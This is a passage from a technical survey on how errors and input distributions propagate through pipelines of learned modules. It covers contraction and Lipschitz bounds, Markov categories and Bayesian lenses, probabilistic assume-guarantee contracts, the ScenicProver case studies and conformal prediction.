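Most useful modules therefore have a c of 1 or close to it. In the running-sum task, a model that adds correctly must give different answers when the previous totals differ, so c is 1. Many processes that eventually stop depending on their starting point still have c = 1 for a single step, as *Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time* (2019) notes. To address this, the paper measures the contraction over several steps together.

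A loop can lose the effects of past errors without losing its task if it receives the task again at each step. A thermostat, for example, always has its target temperature, and only differences in the current temperature die out. This works less well for an agent that builds on its own earlier work, because it has to keep its correct results and discard only its mistakes.

### Modules that amplify differences

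Total variation distance can't grow, but for modules that output numbers it is often already 1, as in the price example. An ordinary distance between numbers avoids this problem, but modules can increase that distance. A module's Lipschitz constant K is the largest factor by which it can multiply the distance between two inputs.

Xu and colleagues prove a theorem about neural module networks that shows the effect of K. In these networks, a parser reads a sequence of T words and chooses a module for each word, and the chosen modules then process an input one after another. Suppose each module's output is within ε_f of the correct output for every input, and the parser chooses wrongly with an average probability of ε_g per step. Suppose also that the distribution of each word given the previous word shifts by at most α after training. Then, with probability at least 1 − Tε_g − T²α, the final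 output is within

T · ε_f · max(K^(T−1), 1)

of the correct one.

The proof replaces the correct modules with the learned ones, one at a time. Each replacement changes that step's output by at most ε_f, and every later module can multiply the change by K. The total change is at most ε_f · (1 + K + … + K^(T−1)). The table gives this sum for ε_f = 0.01.

| K | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
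| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 10.2 | about 10^13 |

The theorem's formula overestimates this sum, which hides the benefit of contraction. For K = 0.5 and 50 steps, the formula gives 0.5 instead of 0.02.

The theorem combines a guarantee for the modules that covers every input they can receive with a guarantee for the parser that holds only on average over a distribution of inputs. A shift in the modules' inputs therefore doesn't weaken their guarantee, but the shift in the words adds T²α to the upper bound on the parser's failure probability. With T = 10, ε_g = 0.1% and α = 0.01%, that bound rises from 1% to 2%.

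This penalty is small because the parser chooses each module using only the current word and the previous module. The distribution of these word-module pairs changes by at most Tα, even though the distribution of whole word sequences can change almost completely over many steps.

The modules' guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Xu and colleagues mainly study networks with one hidden layer that squares its values, so the output is a quadratic function of the input. Just as three points determine a parabola everywhere, enough varied examples determine such a network for all inputs up to a fixed size, provided the correct function has the same form as the network. The paper also proves a version for a restricted class of networks with the more common ReLU units, but the proof requires more than 10^17 training examples even for the smallest networks.

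### Why nobody knows these constants for a language model

Both c and K are maxima over all pairs of inputs. Testing a sample of pairs gives only a lower bound on each. The sensitivities that Nilayam and Nayak measured in commercial pipelines are averages over observed changes, so they can't replace either constant.

For a language model that accepts any prompt, c is almost certainly close to 1, because asking the model to repeat one word or another produces almost entirely different outputs. The value might be smaller for the prompts that arise within one task, but to establish that, a tester would have to find the two prompts whose outputs differ most among an enormous number of possible texts.

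Defining K also requires a measure of distance between texts, and the obvious measures work badly. For example, "do not delete it" and "do now delete it" differ by one letter, but an agent should respond to them in opposite ways.

Inside the model, each token is a vector, so distances are well defined. But transformers rely on self-attention, which updates each token's vector using a weighted mix of the others. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the limit on how much self-attention can amplify a change grows with the length of the text and the size of the vectors, so no single Lipschitz constant K covers all inputs.

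Researchers can modify the architecture to obtain a finite K. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) calculates an upper bound for a whole transformer by multiplying the constants of consecutive operations and adding those of parallel ones. In its design, the attention operation has a constant of 1 as long as its input vectors have a norm of at most 1. But such products grow quickly. If each of 60 layers had a constant of 1.5, the bound would be about 4 × 10^10, even if the model never amplified a real change by that much. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in robustness guarantees, reports no known transformer with certified guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images.

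Even a small K inside the network wouldn't limit changes in the text it writes. If two words are almost equally likely and the system always picks the likelier one, a tiny change in the probabilities can switch the word. The language model then continues from a different text, and the next module receives a different text too.

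## Can category theory track distributions across interfaces?

Bounds such as the chain bound put an upper limit on how far errors spread, but they don't give the inputs that each module receives. Category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes compose, has exact rules for calculating those inputs. Engineers can apply these rules if they know how each module behaves on every input it might receive. For a black-box module, they usually know this only for inputs similar to those it was tested on.

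### Composing Markov kernels

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Two arrows compose if the first ends at the object where the second begins. Composition must not depend on how we group the arrows, and every object needs an identity arrow that changes nothing. Here, an object is the set of values that can appear at an interface, and an arrow is a Markov kernel. If f(y|x) is the probability that one module turns x into y, and g(z|y) describes the next module, the kernel of the two together is

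(g∘f)(z|x) = Σ g(z|y) · f(y|x), summed over all y.

Suppose 70% of a company's messages are questions and 30% are complaints. A router sends 90% of questions and 20% of complaints to an automatic assistant, and the rest to staff. The assistant then receives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69% of all messages. If complaints rise to 60%, the same formula gives 48%. Nobody has to test the router again, because its kernel already gives the routing probabilities for both kinds of message.

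The same calculation works for a chain of any length, so the input distribution and the kernels determine the distribution at every later interface.

Real systems also send one output to several modules or ignore part of an output. *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels, conditional independence* (Fritz, 2019) develops Markov categories to describe such systems. A Markov category has operations for running kernels side by side and for copying or discarding values. Fritz compares ordinary probability theory to programming in machine code, and these operations to a higher-level language. The same rules cover finite probabilities, Gaussian noise and random processes in time. They also cover systems without probabilities that record only the possible outputs for each input.

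Even with the rules, the calculation can require a lot of computation. The router's kernel is a table with two rows, but a language model's kernel has a row for every possible prompt, so in practice engineers would have to estimate the later distributions by running the modules on samples.

### Distributions as part of the type

Programmers use types to catch bad connections before a program runs. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026), a single-author preprint, defines a syntax for wiring agents together, with types such as text, images and JSON (a structured data format). The syntax forbids connecting an agent that writes plain text to one that requires JSON. But it can't detect when composition changes a module's input from newspaper articles to speech transcripts, because both are text.

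A stricter approach makes the distribution part of the type. *Categorical probability spaces, ergodic decompositions, and transitions to equilibrium* (Ensarguet and Perrone, 2023) describes a category whose objects are pairs (X, P), where X is a space of values and P is a distribution on X. An arrow from (X, P) to (Y, R) is a kernel that turns P into R.

In this category, the router is an arrow from (message kinds, 70/30) to (destinations, 69/31). When complaints rise to 60%, the incoming messages belong to a different object, so the old arrow no longer applies. The router's kernel also gives an arrow from the new object, but it ends at (destinations, 48/52), so the modules after the router have a type mismatch too.

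Two kernels count as the same arrow if they are almost surely equal, which for a finite set means they agree on every input that has positive probability. Suppose modules f and g both approve inputs a and b, but f approves c and g rejects it. If a and b each have probability 1/2 and c has probability 0, f and g are the same arrow. If the probabilities change to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, f approves everything and g approves 80%, so the total variation distance between their output distributions is 0.2. The distance would be smaller if f and g behaved more similarly on c.

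For a finite set of inputs, an arrow from (X, P) contains exactly what a tester could learn about a module from unlimited samples of P. It doesn't determine what the module does under another distribution Q, because modules that are the same arrow under P can be different arrows under Q. Ensarguet and Perrone also prove that removing a region of probability zero from a space produces an equivalent space. In the example, the space {a, b, c} with probability 0 for c is equivalent to {a, b}, so an engineer couldn't use the category to detect a problem with c.

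These types are too strict to serve as an alarm. Increasing the share of questions from 70% to 70.1% produces a new object. If engineers treated every mismatch as a fault, they would have to investigate every harmless update.

### When equality carries over

Some results remain valid after the distribution changes from P to Q. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event that has probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. In that case, two modules that are almost surely equal under P are also almost surely equal under Q. *Absolute continuity, supports and idempotent splitting in categorical probability* (Fritz, Gonda and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to define absolute continuity in any Markov category.

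They also show that, in ordinary probability theory, further processing preserves the condition. If the distribution of new messages at the start of a pipeline is absolutely continuous with respect to the old one, and the modules stay the same, the condition holds at every later interface, so engineers would only have to check it once, at the start.

Anyone replacing a module has to compare the old and new versions input by input, because it isn't enough that the new version only produces outputs the old one sometimes produced. Fritz and colleagues give a counterexample, which we can describe with routers. The old router sends every question to the assistant and half of the complaints to staff. The new router sends half of the questions and half of the complaints to staff. Both routers use the same two destinations, but in a system that receives only questions, the old router sends no messages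 to staff and the new one sends them half.

If both modules are continuous functions, equality can carry over even without absolute continuity. Two functions that agree on numbers drawn evenly from the interval between 0 and 1 could still differ at exactly 1/2, since that number has probability zero. But if they are continuous, they can't differ at 1/2 while agreeing at almost all numbers around it. Fritz and colleagues prove more generally that continuous kernels that are almost surely equal agree on the whole support of the distribution, roughly the region it fills. Requiring continuity thus extends the test result to inputs the test would never include. Continuity doesn't help for text treated as separate strings, because strings have no arbitrarily close neighbours.

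### Small errors instead of zero errors

Testers can rarely use almost-sure equality for learned modules, because these modules usually have small but nonzero error rates. Suppose c has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under P. Then f and g are no longer almost surely equal, although a test on 1,000 samples would show no difference about 90% of the time. If c's probability later rises to 20% under Q, f and g disagree 2,000 times as often, even though Q is still absolutely continuous with respect to P.

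The factor of 2,000 is the density ratio M from the ratio bound. On a finite set, absolute continuity means only that M is finite, but the ratio bound depends on how large M is. A language model that samples without excluding unlikely words gives every text a positive probability, so any other distribution of texts is absolutely continuous with respect to the model's output distribution.

A useful theory therefore has to measure how different two arrows are. Perrone (2022), in *Markov Categories and Entropy*, adds a divergence D, a measure of difference that need not be symmetric. It has to satisfy

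D(g∘f, g′∘f′) ≤ D(f, f′) + D(g, g′),

and a similar rule for modules that run side by side. The difference between two systems with the same wiring is then at most the sum of the differences between their parts. Total variation distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence both work, but some other measures from information theory don't.

This inequality resembles the chain bound, but D(f, f′) is the largest difference over all inputs. In the approval example, the distance between f and g is 1 whether c has probability 0.2, 0.0001 or 0. Unlike a test result, D does not depend on the input distribution. A learned module that fails completely on one input is at the maximum distance from its correct version. The chain bound avoids this by averaging over the inputs each module receives in the reference pipeline.

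Perrone's proof for the Kullback–Leibler divergence starts from an exact formula that also uses an average. Suppose one system has input distribution p and module f, and another has p′ and f′. If we record both the input and the output,

D(whole record) = D(p, p′) + Σ p(x) · D(f(x), f′(x)).

The first term measures the change in the inputs. The second measures the change in the module, averaged over the inputs of the first system. Perrone then replaces this average with the largest change on any single input, so that the result holds for every input distribution.

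Engineers could estimate the second term from logs if both modules report the probabilities of their outputs. They would take outputs from the first module and compare the probabilities that the two modules assign to those outputs. The result would show how much the module's behaviour has changed, but not whether the change does harm.

Perrone also defines a conditional divergence, which measures how far two kernels are from almost-sure equality under a given distribution. This fits the problem better than the largest difference over all inputs. Perrone and Van Belle (2024) found that worst-case distance too strict for another purpose in *Convergence of martingales via enriched dagger categories*. They needed a weaker notion of convergence for sequences of kernels, so they replaced the distance with a topology, which defines convergence without a single measure of distance. That was enough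 for their theorems, but a pipeline engineer also needs to measure the remaining error.

### Why a distribution for each wire is not enough

Suppose two sensors are each wrong 10% of the time. They are both wrong at the same time in 0% of cases if their errors never coincide, 1% if their errors are independent, and 10% if their errors always coincide. The sensors' individual error rates therefore don't determine how often both are wrong together.

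The difference affects any module that uses both readings. If each reading is either "yes" or "no", an alarm for disagreement goes off 20% of the time when the errors never coincide, but it never goes off when they always coincide. The module that handles these alarms would receive very different inputs in the two cases, although each sensor's own output distribution is the same in both.

Absolute continuity has the same problem. Suppose the two sensors were never wrong together during testing, but later they are wrong together 1% of the time, while each still has an error rate of 10%. Each sensor's distribution is unchanged, so a check on either wire would find nothing. But the joint error had probability zero during testing, so the test results don't cover how the next module responds to it.

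Banu gives the formula for partly related errors. If a generator makes an error with probability p, a verifier misses it with probability q, and the correlation between the two events is ρ, the probability of both is

pq + ρ · √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

With p and q both 10%, a correlation of 0.3 raises the probability of an undetected error from 1% to 3.7%. Banu cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A verifier built on the same language model as the generator may also tend to fail on the same inputs as the generator.

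Copying is a common source of such dependence. If a system sends one document to two reviewers, and both fail on the same difficult tenth of documents, they are always wrong together. Applying each reviewer's full kernel to the documents would show this overlap, which can't be calculated from the two 10% error rates alone.

For the same reason, copying causes difficulties in the category of pairs (X, P), where placing two objects side by side gives the joint distribution for independent values. If 70% of messages are questions and 30% are complaints, two independent messages are of different kinds 42% of the time, but two copies of one message never are. Ensarguet and Perrone explain that copying is therefore not, in general, an arrow from (X, P) to (X, P) placed side by side with itself. It is one only if the copied value isn't random at all.

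We can still describe copying by giving the pair of wires one joint distribution, in which the two values are always equal. But then types belong to groups of wires. Describing ten yes-or-no wires takes ten numbers if each wire has its own distribution, and up to 1,023 if they share a joint distribution.

The wiring diagram can reduce this number. If two wires have no common source and neither affects the other, their values are independent. Similar rules show when two values are independent given a third. These rules assume that the diagram is complete. Perrone notes that the composition of kernels models devices whose sources of noise are independent. If a fault on a shared server affects two modules, the diagram needs a wire for the server's state.

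### Checking a theorem about error amplification

Banu also presents a theorem about how errors grow in a team of agents. Each of n agents works on a separate subtask and makes an error with probability p. The team fails if any error reaches the final output. The amplification factor A is the team's failure probability divided by p, and

A ≤ n.

If a central agent reviews the work and catches each error with probability d, the bound becomes n · (1 − d).

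The theorem assumes independent errors, but these two bounds hold without that assumption. The probability that at least one error gets through is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. If three agents each have a 10% error rate, the team without a reviewer fails 10% of the time when the errors always coincide, 27.1% when they are independent, and 30% when they never coincide. The factor A therefore ranges from 1 to 3, and Banu's exact formula, which requires independence, gives 2.71.

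Dependence can still reduce d, the share of errors that the reviewer catches. A reviewer that compares related answers can notice when they conflict, but if all the agents misread an instruction in the same way, their answers will agree. A value of d measured on unrelated errors would then be too high. d can also change if the reviewer receives a kind of answer that its test didn't include.

Banu cites Kim and colleagues' trace-level factors as support for the theorem's prediction that independent teams amplify errors more than centralised ones. But the theorem is about failure rates, so the task-level factors are a fairer comparison. They are in the predicted order and well below 3, the theorem's limit for a team of three agents, which Banu gives as the usual team size.

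The argument uses category theory to describe which agents can observe which outputs, but its numerical result comes from adding probabilities. Banu acknowledges that the wiring syntax alone doesn't support claims about behaviour, which also need assumptions about the agents.

### Bayesian lenses

A module's output is also evidence about its input. In the router example, 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of all messages are complaints that go to the assistant. The assistant receives 69% of all messages, so complaints make up 6/69, or 8.7%, of its inputs. After complaints rise to 60% of all messages, they make up 12/48, or 25%, of its inputs. The router's kernel hasn't changed, but an engineer who sees a message go to the assistant should now consider it more likely to be a complaint.

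This backward calculation is the Bayesian inverse. Di Meglio, Heunen and colleagues (2025), in *Dagger Categories of Relations*, write it for finite sets as

f†(x|y) = f(y|x) · P(x) / R(y),

where R is the output distribution that f produces from P. The inverse depends on P, so a kernel f has a different inverse for each input distribution.

In 2020, Smithe introduced Bayesian lenses to track this dependence. A Bayesian lens consists of a kernel f and a rule that gives a backward kernel for each input distribution. When two lenses compose, the first module's backward kernel uses the pipeline's input distribution P, but the second module's must use the distribution that the first module produces from P. We therefore have to calculate the distributions forward through the pipeline before reasoning backward. If P changes, every backward kernel may change too.

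A classifier trained to estimate from a message's destination whether the message was a complaint learns a backward kernel for the mix of messages in its training data. If the mix changes, its estimates become wrong even if the router works as before. With a lens, engineers could calculate the correction from the router's kernel and the new mix instead of collecting new training data.

The formula divides by R(y), so it fails when R(y) is zero. Di Meglio and colleagues avoid this by requiring every value to have positive probability. In the more general setting of Fritz and colleagues, Bayesian inverses are unique only up to almost-sure equality. If the router starts sending messages to a third destination, one that never appeared under the old distribution, the old backward kernel doesn't determine what engineers should infer from that destination.

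### Loops

*Parametric Iteration in Resource Theories* (Di Giorgio, Sobocinski and Voorneveld, 2025) describes one step of a loop as an arrow that takes a state and an input and returns an output and a new state. Repeating the step k times gives a process that turns k inputs into k outputs and passes the state from each step to the next. For an agent, the state could be its context and files, the inputs its tool results, and the outputs its actions.

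If the distribution is part of the type, the state usually has a different type at each step. The model described earlier makes a mistake at 1% of steps and has a 20% chance of repairing it at each later step. The probability of an unrepaired mistake keeps rising towards 4.8%, and a step leaves the distribution unchanged only at that limit. An arrow from (X, P) back to itself therefore describes a process whose distribution no longer changes, which Ensarguet and Perrone interpret as a stationary Markov chain.

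Many agents never reach such a limit, because their context grows with every turn. A description of them has to allow types to change between steps. Monoidal streams, which Di Lavore, de Felice and Román introduced in 2022, allow this. A monoidal stream is a sequence of steps, each of which can have its own input and output types and passes a memory to the next. Feedback is delayed, so an output can affect the next step but not the step that produced it. If the steps are Markov kernels, the stream is a random process that responds to inputs over time.

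Di Giorgio and colleagues also measure the distance between repeated processes, with cryptography in mind. Roughly, they count two processes as equivalent if the distance between them approaches zero as a parameter, such as the length of a secret key, grows. One of their examples uses a biased coin to imitate a fair one. We toss the coin twice, count heads-tails as heads and tails-heads as tails, and try again if both tosses are the same. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the chance of still having no result is 82% after one attempt, 14% after ten and 0.005% after fifty.

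Composition and iteration provably preserve this kind of equivalence. Learned modules generally don't meet its condition, because their error rate per step doesn't shrink as the number of steps grows.

Feedback through the outside world adds another unknown kernel. When a company's predictions affect its customers, the customers' response is a step in the loop. The diagram can show this step, but the company still has to find out how customers respond.

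### When part of a kernel is unknown

We can track every distribution that fits what we know, instead of a single one. Suppose a module's only possible inputs are a, b and c. It approves a and b, but nobody has tested it on c. If c now has probability 20%, the module approves between 80% and 100% of inputs.

Convex sets of distributions are the usual way to calculate with such ranges, but the result can depend on the order of unrelated steps. Suppose one module tosses a fair coin and another picks heads or tails by an unknown method without seeing the toss. The pick matches the toss exactly half the time. If we calculate the toss first, however, the convex-set method also includes picks that depend on the toss, so the calculated probability of a match can be anything from 0 to 1.

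Liell-Cock and Staton published a solution in 2025, based on Markov categories. They name each unknown choice, so the calculation records whether two uncertainties come from the same choice, which gives narrower ranges. Suppose two modules both send the same input c to the untested module, which always returns the same output for the same input. If we treated the two outputs as separate unknowns, the calculation would include cases where they differ, so we give them the same name.

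Even the best calculation can only keep the uncertainty from growing more than necessary. Suppose a pipeline has five modules, and engineers know each module's kernel only on the inputs its test covered. If each module receives an untested input in 5% of the runs that were covered until then, the engineers can track 0.95^5, or about 77%, of runs to the end. As far as they know, the other 23% could produce any output. If an upstream update raises the 5% to 30% at each module, they can track only about 17%.

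Category theory can therefore track distributions across interfaces, but someone has to supply the missing parts of the kernels. If engineers can run the black box, they can sample its outputs on the new inputs, but they still have to judge whether those outputs are right. Otherwise, they need either an assumption about its behavior on untested inputs, such as continuity, or a promise from its supplier, which a probabilistic contract can state precisely.

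## Can verification tools track distributions when a component is a black box?

Engineers who can't look inside a module can still ask its supplier what it does and under which conditions. A contract records the supplier's promise in a form that a program can combine with other promises. It lists the inputs that the promise covers, but it describes a distribution only if it also limits how often each kind of input occurs.

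### Assume-guarantee contracts

An assume-guarantee contract states that a component delivers a guarantee whenever its inputs or environment meet an assumption. For example, a radar might promise to report the distance to the car in front to within 0.1 metres, provided that this car is at least 1.8 metres wide. Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, give the usual definition. Let M be the set of behaviours the component can produce, A the set that meets the assumption, and G the set that meets the guarantee. The component satisfies the contract if

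M ∩ A ⊆ G.

Behind a motorcycle, the radar can report any distance at all without breaking its contract.

One contract refines another if it assumes less and guarantees more. A radar that is accurate to 0.05 metres behind any car at least 1.5 metres wide can therefore replace the first radar anywhere. To connect two components, engineers check whether one's guarantee implies the other's assumption. Any part of the assumption that the guarantee doesn't imply becomes an assumption of the combined system.

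A learned module rarely meets a guarantee on every input in a set that engineers can describe, so its contract must allow for some failures.

### Contracts with probabilities

Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, attach a probability distribution to some of a component's inputs. The other inputs are non-deterministic, meaning they can take any value with any frequency. A component satisfies the contract with level β if, with probability at least β over the random inputs, it delivers its guarantee whatever the non-deterministic inputs are. A manufacturer could give a supplier the distribution and ask for a part that works in 90% of runs.

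If two components each satisfy their contract with a level of 0.9, the combination satisfies the combined contract with a level of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But Delahaye and Caillaud define the combination only if the two contracts have separate random inputs and neither component produces a random input of the other. This rules out the connection that causes composition-induced shift, where one module's output is another's input.

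Delahaye and Caillaud don't consider this a major restriction. It may not be one in reliability analysis, where the random inputs can be failures of separate parts. For other cases they propose a wrapper that chooses between the random value and the value from the upstream component. The contract doesn't specify how the wrapper chooses, so the downstream component's guarantee has to hold for any value it might receive. For example, the module that errs on 2% of easy customer messages and 30% of hard ones can guarantee a success rate of 95.2% if 90% of messages are easy, but at most 70% if the type of message is non-deterministic.

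Li and colleagues instead put probabilities inside the assumptions and guarantees. One of their examples requires a room's temperature to be comfortable with a confidence above 80% at any time of day. Such contracts can limit a distribution at an interface. Suppose a filter guarantees that at least 90% of the messages it passes on are easy, and the next module assumes this. If the module's error rates on easy and hard messages stay the same, its overall error rate is at most 4.8%. Engineers can then replace the filter without retesting the module, provided the new filter meets the same guarantee. Such a contract is more practical than a distribution-typed interface because it allows small changes in the mix of easy and hard messages.

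Engineers still have to verify the filter's guarantee. Li and colleagues verify such guarantees for linear systems with known equations and known random disturbances. If the disturbances are normally distributed, for example, they can turn a requirement such as "with probability at least 0.7" into an ordinary inequality and give it to an optimisation program. A black box has no known equations, so engineers have to test it. The test result depends on the mix of messages the filter received during the test, so they also have to verify the mix that the upstream module sends.

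### How ScenicProver works

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines tests of black-box components with proofs about simpler ones. Its main example is an automatic emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 metres behind the car in front.

The engineer first writes a program in Scenic, a language for describing random scenes. The program samples features such as the weather and the width of the car in front, and a simulator then runs the scene forward. Each run produces a trace, which records the state of the system and its environment at every time step.

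Next, the engineer divides the system into components and declares what each one receives and produces. A perception system estimates the distance, a control system sets the throttle, and an actuator changes the speed. The perception system contains a radar, a laser, a camera, and a filter that takes the median of their readings. Any component can be a black box if the simulator can run it.

The engineer then writes the contracts. The radar has the contract described above, and the laser's contract guarantees the same accuracy in weather without rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. If the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance, the median is too, whatever the camera reports, so nobody needs to know how the camera's errors are distributed. The control system's contract guarantees full braking when the estimated distance falls below a threshold, and the actuator's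 contract guarantees that full braking reduces the speed by a certain amount.

Each contract needs evidence. Vin and colleagues proved the contracts for the median filter and the braking rule in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They tested perception in simulation for scenes in which the radar's or the laser's contract doesn't apply. The tool calculates a lower bound on the probability of success from the share of successful runs. They simply assumed that the radar and laser satisfy their contracts, that the speedometer is accurate, and that the actuator satisfies its contract with a probability of at least 99%.

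Finally, the tool combines the evidence. If two components meet their contracts with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, then both do so with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

As in the chain bound, this adds the failure probabilities, so the failures need not be independent. A Lean proof shows that the components' guarantees together imply that the car stays more than 5 metres away.

The tool also combines evidence about different conditions, using a rule that Vin and colleagues call a weak merge. Suppose a condition holds with probability a, and a component succeeds with probability at least p₁ when it holds and p₂ when it doesn't. The overall probability of success is then at least a · p₁ + (1 − a) · p₂. In the braking example, both sensors' guarantees apply in 35% of scenes, so a is 0.35 and p₁ is 1. The tool can count these scenes as successes without simulating them because the weather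 and the other car's width don't change during a scene.

### Two case studies

In the other case study, a drone has to fly along a wall while staying more than a metre from the wall and the floor. One of its position sensors uses satellites, and the other uses a camera and motion sensors. Their guarantees apply when reception is good and the wind is light. The table compares the results after eight hours of simulation, at confidence levels of 99.8% for the car and 99.9% for the drone.

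| Case study | Scenes covered without simulation | Lower bound for the baseline | Lower bound with ScenicProver's merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

The drone did not fail in any simulated run, which makes its results easy to check. After n successes and no failures, the lower bound on the probability of success at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). The baseline had 1,752 runs, which gives 99.61%. The merged analysis had 1,738 runs and counted another 1,980 scenes as successes, which gives 99.81%. The improvement comes entirely from scenes that nobody simulated, so it is only as reliable as the assumptions about the sensors and the drone's response to commands.

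The improvement for the car is harder to explain. Perception failed in 220 of the baseline's 3,594 completed runs, or 6.1%. In the merged analysis, it failed in 197 of 3,643 completed runs outside the guaranteed conditions, or 5.4%. If perception never failed inside those conditions, the baseline failure rate over all scenes should have been about 3.5%. With this many runs, the gap between 3.5% and 6.1% is very unlikely to be chance. Perhaps the simulated sensors sometimes violated their guarantees, in which case the baseline counted failures that the merged analysis excluded by assumption. The two sets of runs may also have differed in some other way.

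Only the drone baseline tests the system as a whole, although Vin and colleagues describe both baselines that way. The detailed results for the car show that its baseline also combined simulated perception with proofs about the control system and an assumed 99% for the actuator. Neither case study contains a trained neural network. The sensors are programs that add random errors to the true values, so the results show how to combine evidence but not how a learned module responds to unfamiliar inputs.

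Writing the proofs may become less of an obstacle. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the braking proofs by hand, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks the proofs either way.

### What engineers must retest after a change

ScenicProver tests a component by running the whole system in the simulator and checking the component's contract on the resulting traces. The component therefore receives its inputs from the components it will work with, so its test distribution is the induced distribution. There is no composition-induced shift as long as the system stays the same and the Scenic program describes the real environment accurately. Vin and colleagues leave differences between simulation and reality to future work.

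The rule for combining components requires both lower bounds to hold for the same distribution of traces, but that distribution can change when a component changes. Suppose a new camera model overestimates distances in the rain. The car then brakes later, and the other components face situations that were rare in the earlier tests.

The paper's introduction says that engineers need to retest or verify only the components that have changed. The theorems support this for proofs but not for test results.

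| Evidence about an unchanged component | Does it still apply after another component changes? |
|---|---|
| Lean proof | Yes, because it covers every possible trace |
| Supplier's promise under stated conditions | Yes, if the promise is true and the conditions still hold |
| Simulation test | Only for the old distribution of traces |
| Assumed probability, such as the actuator's 99% | Only if it also holds for the new distribution |

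If the old tests gave a lower bound of 97% and the two distributions are at most 2% apart, the distance bound still guarantees 95%. But that distance is as hard to estimate for long traces as for long texts. In the braking example, a change to the controller might matter little, because the radar's and laser's failures depend on the other car's width and the weather, which the controller can't affect.

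### Calculating the output distribution with an error bound

Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, calculate approximately which distribution comes out of a module that turns numbers into numbers. They assume that the true input distribution is within a Wasserstein distance θ of a known distribution P. Their method replaces P with a finite list of points, each with its own probability, and runs the module on every point. Suppose this replacement moves probability by an average distance of at most θ_d, and the module's Lipschitz constant is K. The true output distribution is then within

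K · (θ + θ_d)

of the calculated one. For the next module, the calculated distribution takes the place of P and this bound takes the place of θ.

The constant K is often too pessimistic because it reflects the module's steepest response, even if only rare inputs produce it. Figueiredo and colleagues therefore calculate a separate limit around each point. Their example is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks. Its Lipschitz constant is 0.25, but moving away from an input of 5 changes the output by at most 0.13 times the distance moved. If θ + θ_d is 0.4 and the list contains only the point 5, the bound falls from 0.1 to 0.052. According to the paper, such bounds can be orders of magnitude tighter than those based on K. Under relatively mild conditions, the error settles at a fixed value when a system applies the same module indefinitely.

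This method comes closer than a contract to tracking a distribution across interfaces, but engineers need to know enough about the module to bound its response to every possible input. They can calculate such bounds from a neural network's weights, but a supplier may give access only to its outputs. The number of points can also grow quickly with the number of dimensions. The paper's general convergence theorem uses a regular grid, and ten intervals along each of ten dimensions make 10 billion cells. Placing more points where inputs are likely reduces this number, and the experiments include a ten-dimensional model of a neural network. Text is much harder because it has no obvious measure of distance.

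### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with black boxes because it uses only their outputs and the correct answers. Suppose a model's price estimates were within $50 of the true price in 90% of a large set of past cases. A range of $50 on either side of the next estimate then contains the true price about 90% of the time, provided the new case is exchangeable with the old ones. Exchangeable means that every order of the cases, old and new, is equally likely.

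Engineers can treat an entire pipeline as one model and calibrate it this way. The errors they measure then include any effect of shift between modules. But like other whole-system tests, the calibration becomes outdated after an update and doesn't locate the cause of an error.

Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling*, divide the error between two modules. In their example, one model uses semiconductor prices to estimate demand for new cars, and another uses this demand to predict used-car prices. Let x be the true demand, x̂ the estimated demand, y the true price, and μ the downstream model. They define

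downstream error = |y − μ(x)|,

upstream error = | |y − μ(x)| − |y − μ(x̂)| |.

Suppose the true price index is 100, and the downstream model predicts 96 from the true demand and 90 from the estimated demand. The downstream error is 4 and the upstream error is 6, which add up to the total error of 10. The total error is never larger than the sum of the upstream and downstream errors.

Engineers build a range around the prediction from two limits, one that the upstream error exceeded in a share c of past cases and one that the downstream error exceeded in a share d. The range extends by the sum of these limits on either side of the prediction. If the cases are exchangeable, it contains the true value with probability at least 1 − c − d, which is 90% when c and d are both 5%.

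This division also saves work after an upstream update. The downstream error doesn't depend on the upstream model, so its limit stays valid. To update the upstream limit, engineers only have to run the new model on the stored cases, as long as they didn't train it on those cases.

However, the upstream error can miss a problem. If the true outcome is 100 and the downstream model predicts 96 from the true demand and 104 from the estimate, both predictions are off by 4, so the upstream error is zero even though the estimate moved the prediction by 8. The measure also doesn't separate error propagation from shift, since a wrong demand estimate and an unfamiliar one can both increase it. Engineers also need the true intermediate value for past cases, and there may be no such value if the upstream module writes a plan or a summary.

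In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on synthetic, supply-chain and stock-market data, the method improved coverage when a shift affected one of the two stages. An adaptive version keeps adjusting the ranges as true values arrive, so it helps only if engineers learn those values soon enough.

In 2024, Ramalingam, Park and Bastani extended conformal prediction to programs that call learned models. Each call returns a set of possible answers, and the program calculates with all of them. For example, if a model reads the quantity on a receipt as 1 or 7 and the price as $4 or $9, the total is $4, $9, $28 or $63. If each set contains the correct value at least 95% of the time, the set of totals contains the correct one at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the calibration data resemble the inputs that the models receive inside the program. The sets can also become too large to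 be useful after many calls.

### Entry and exit conditions

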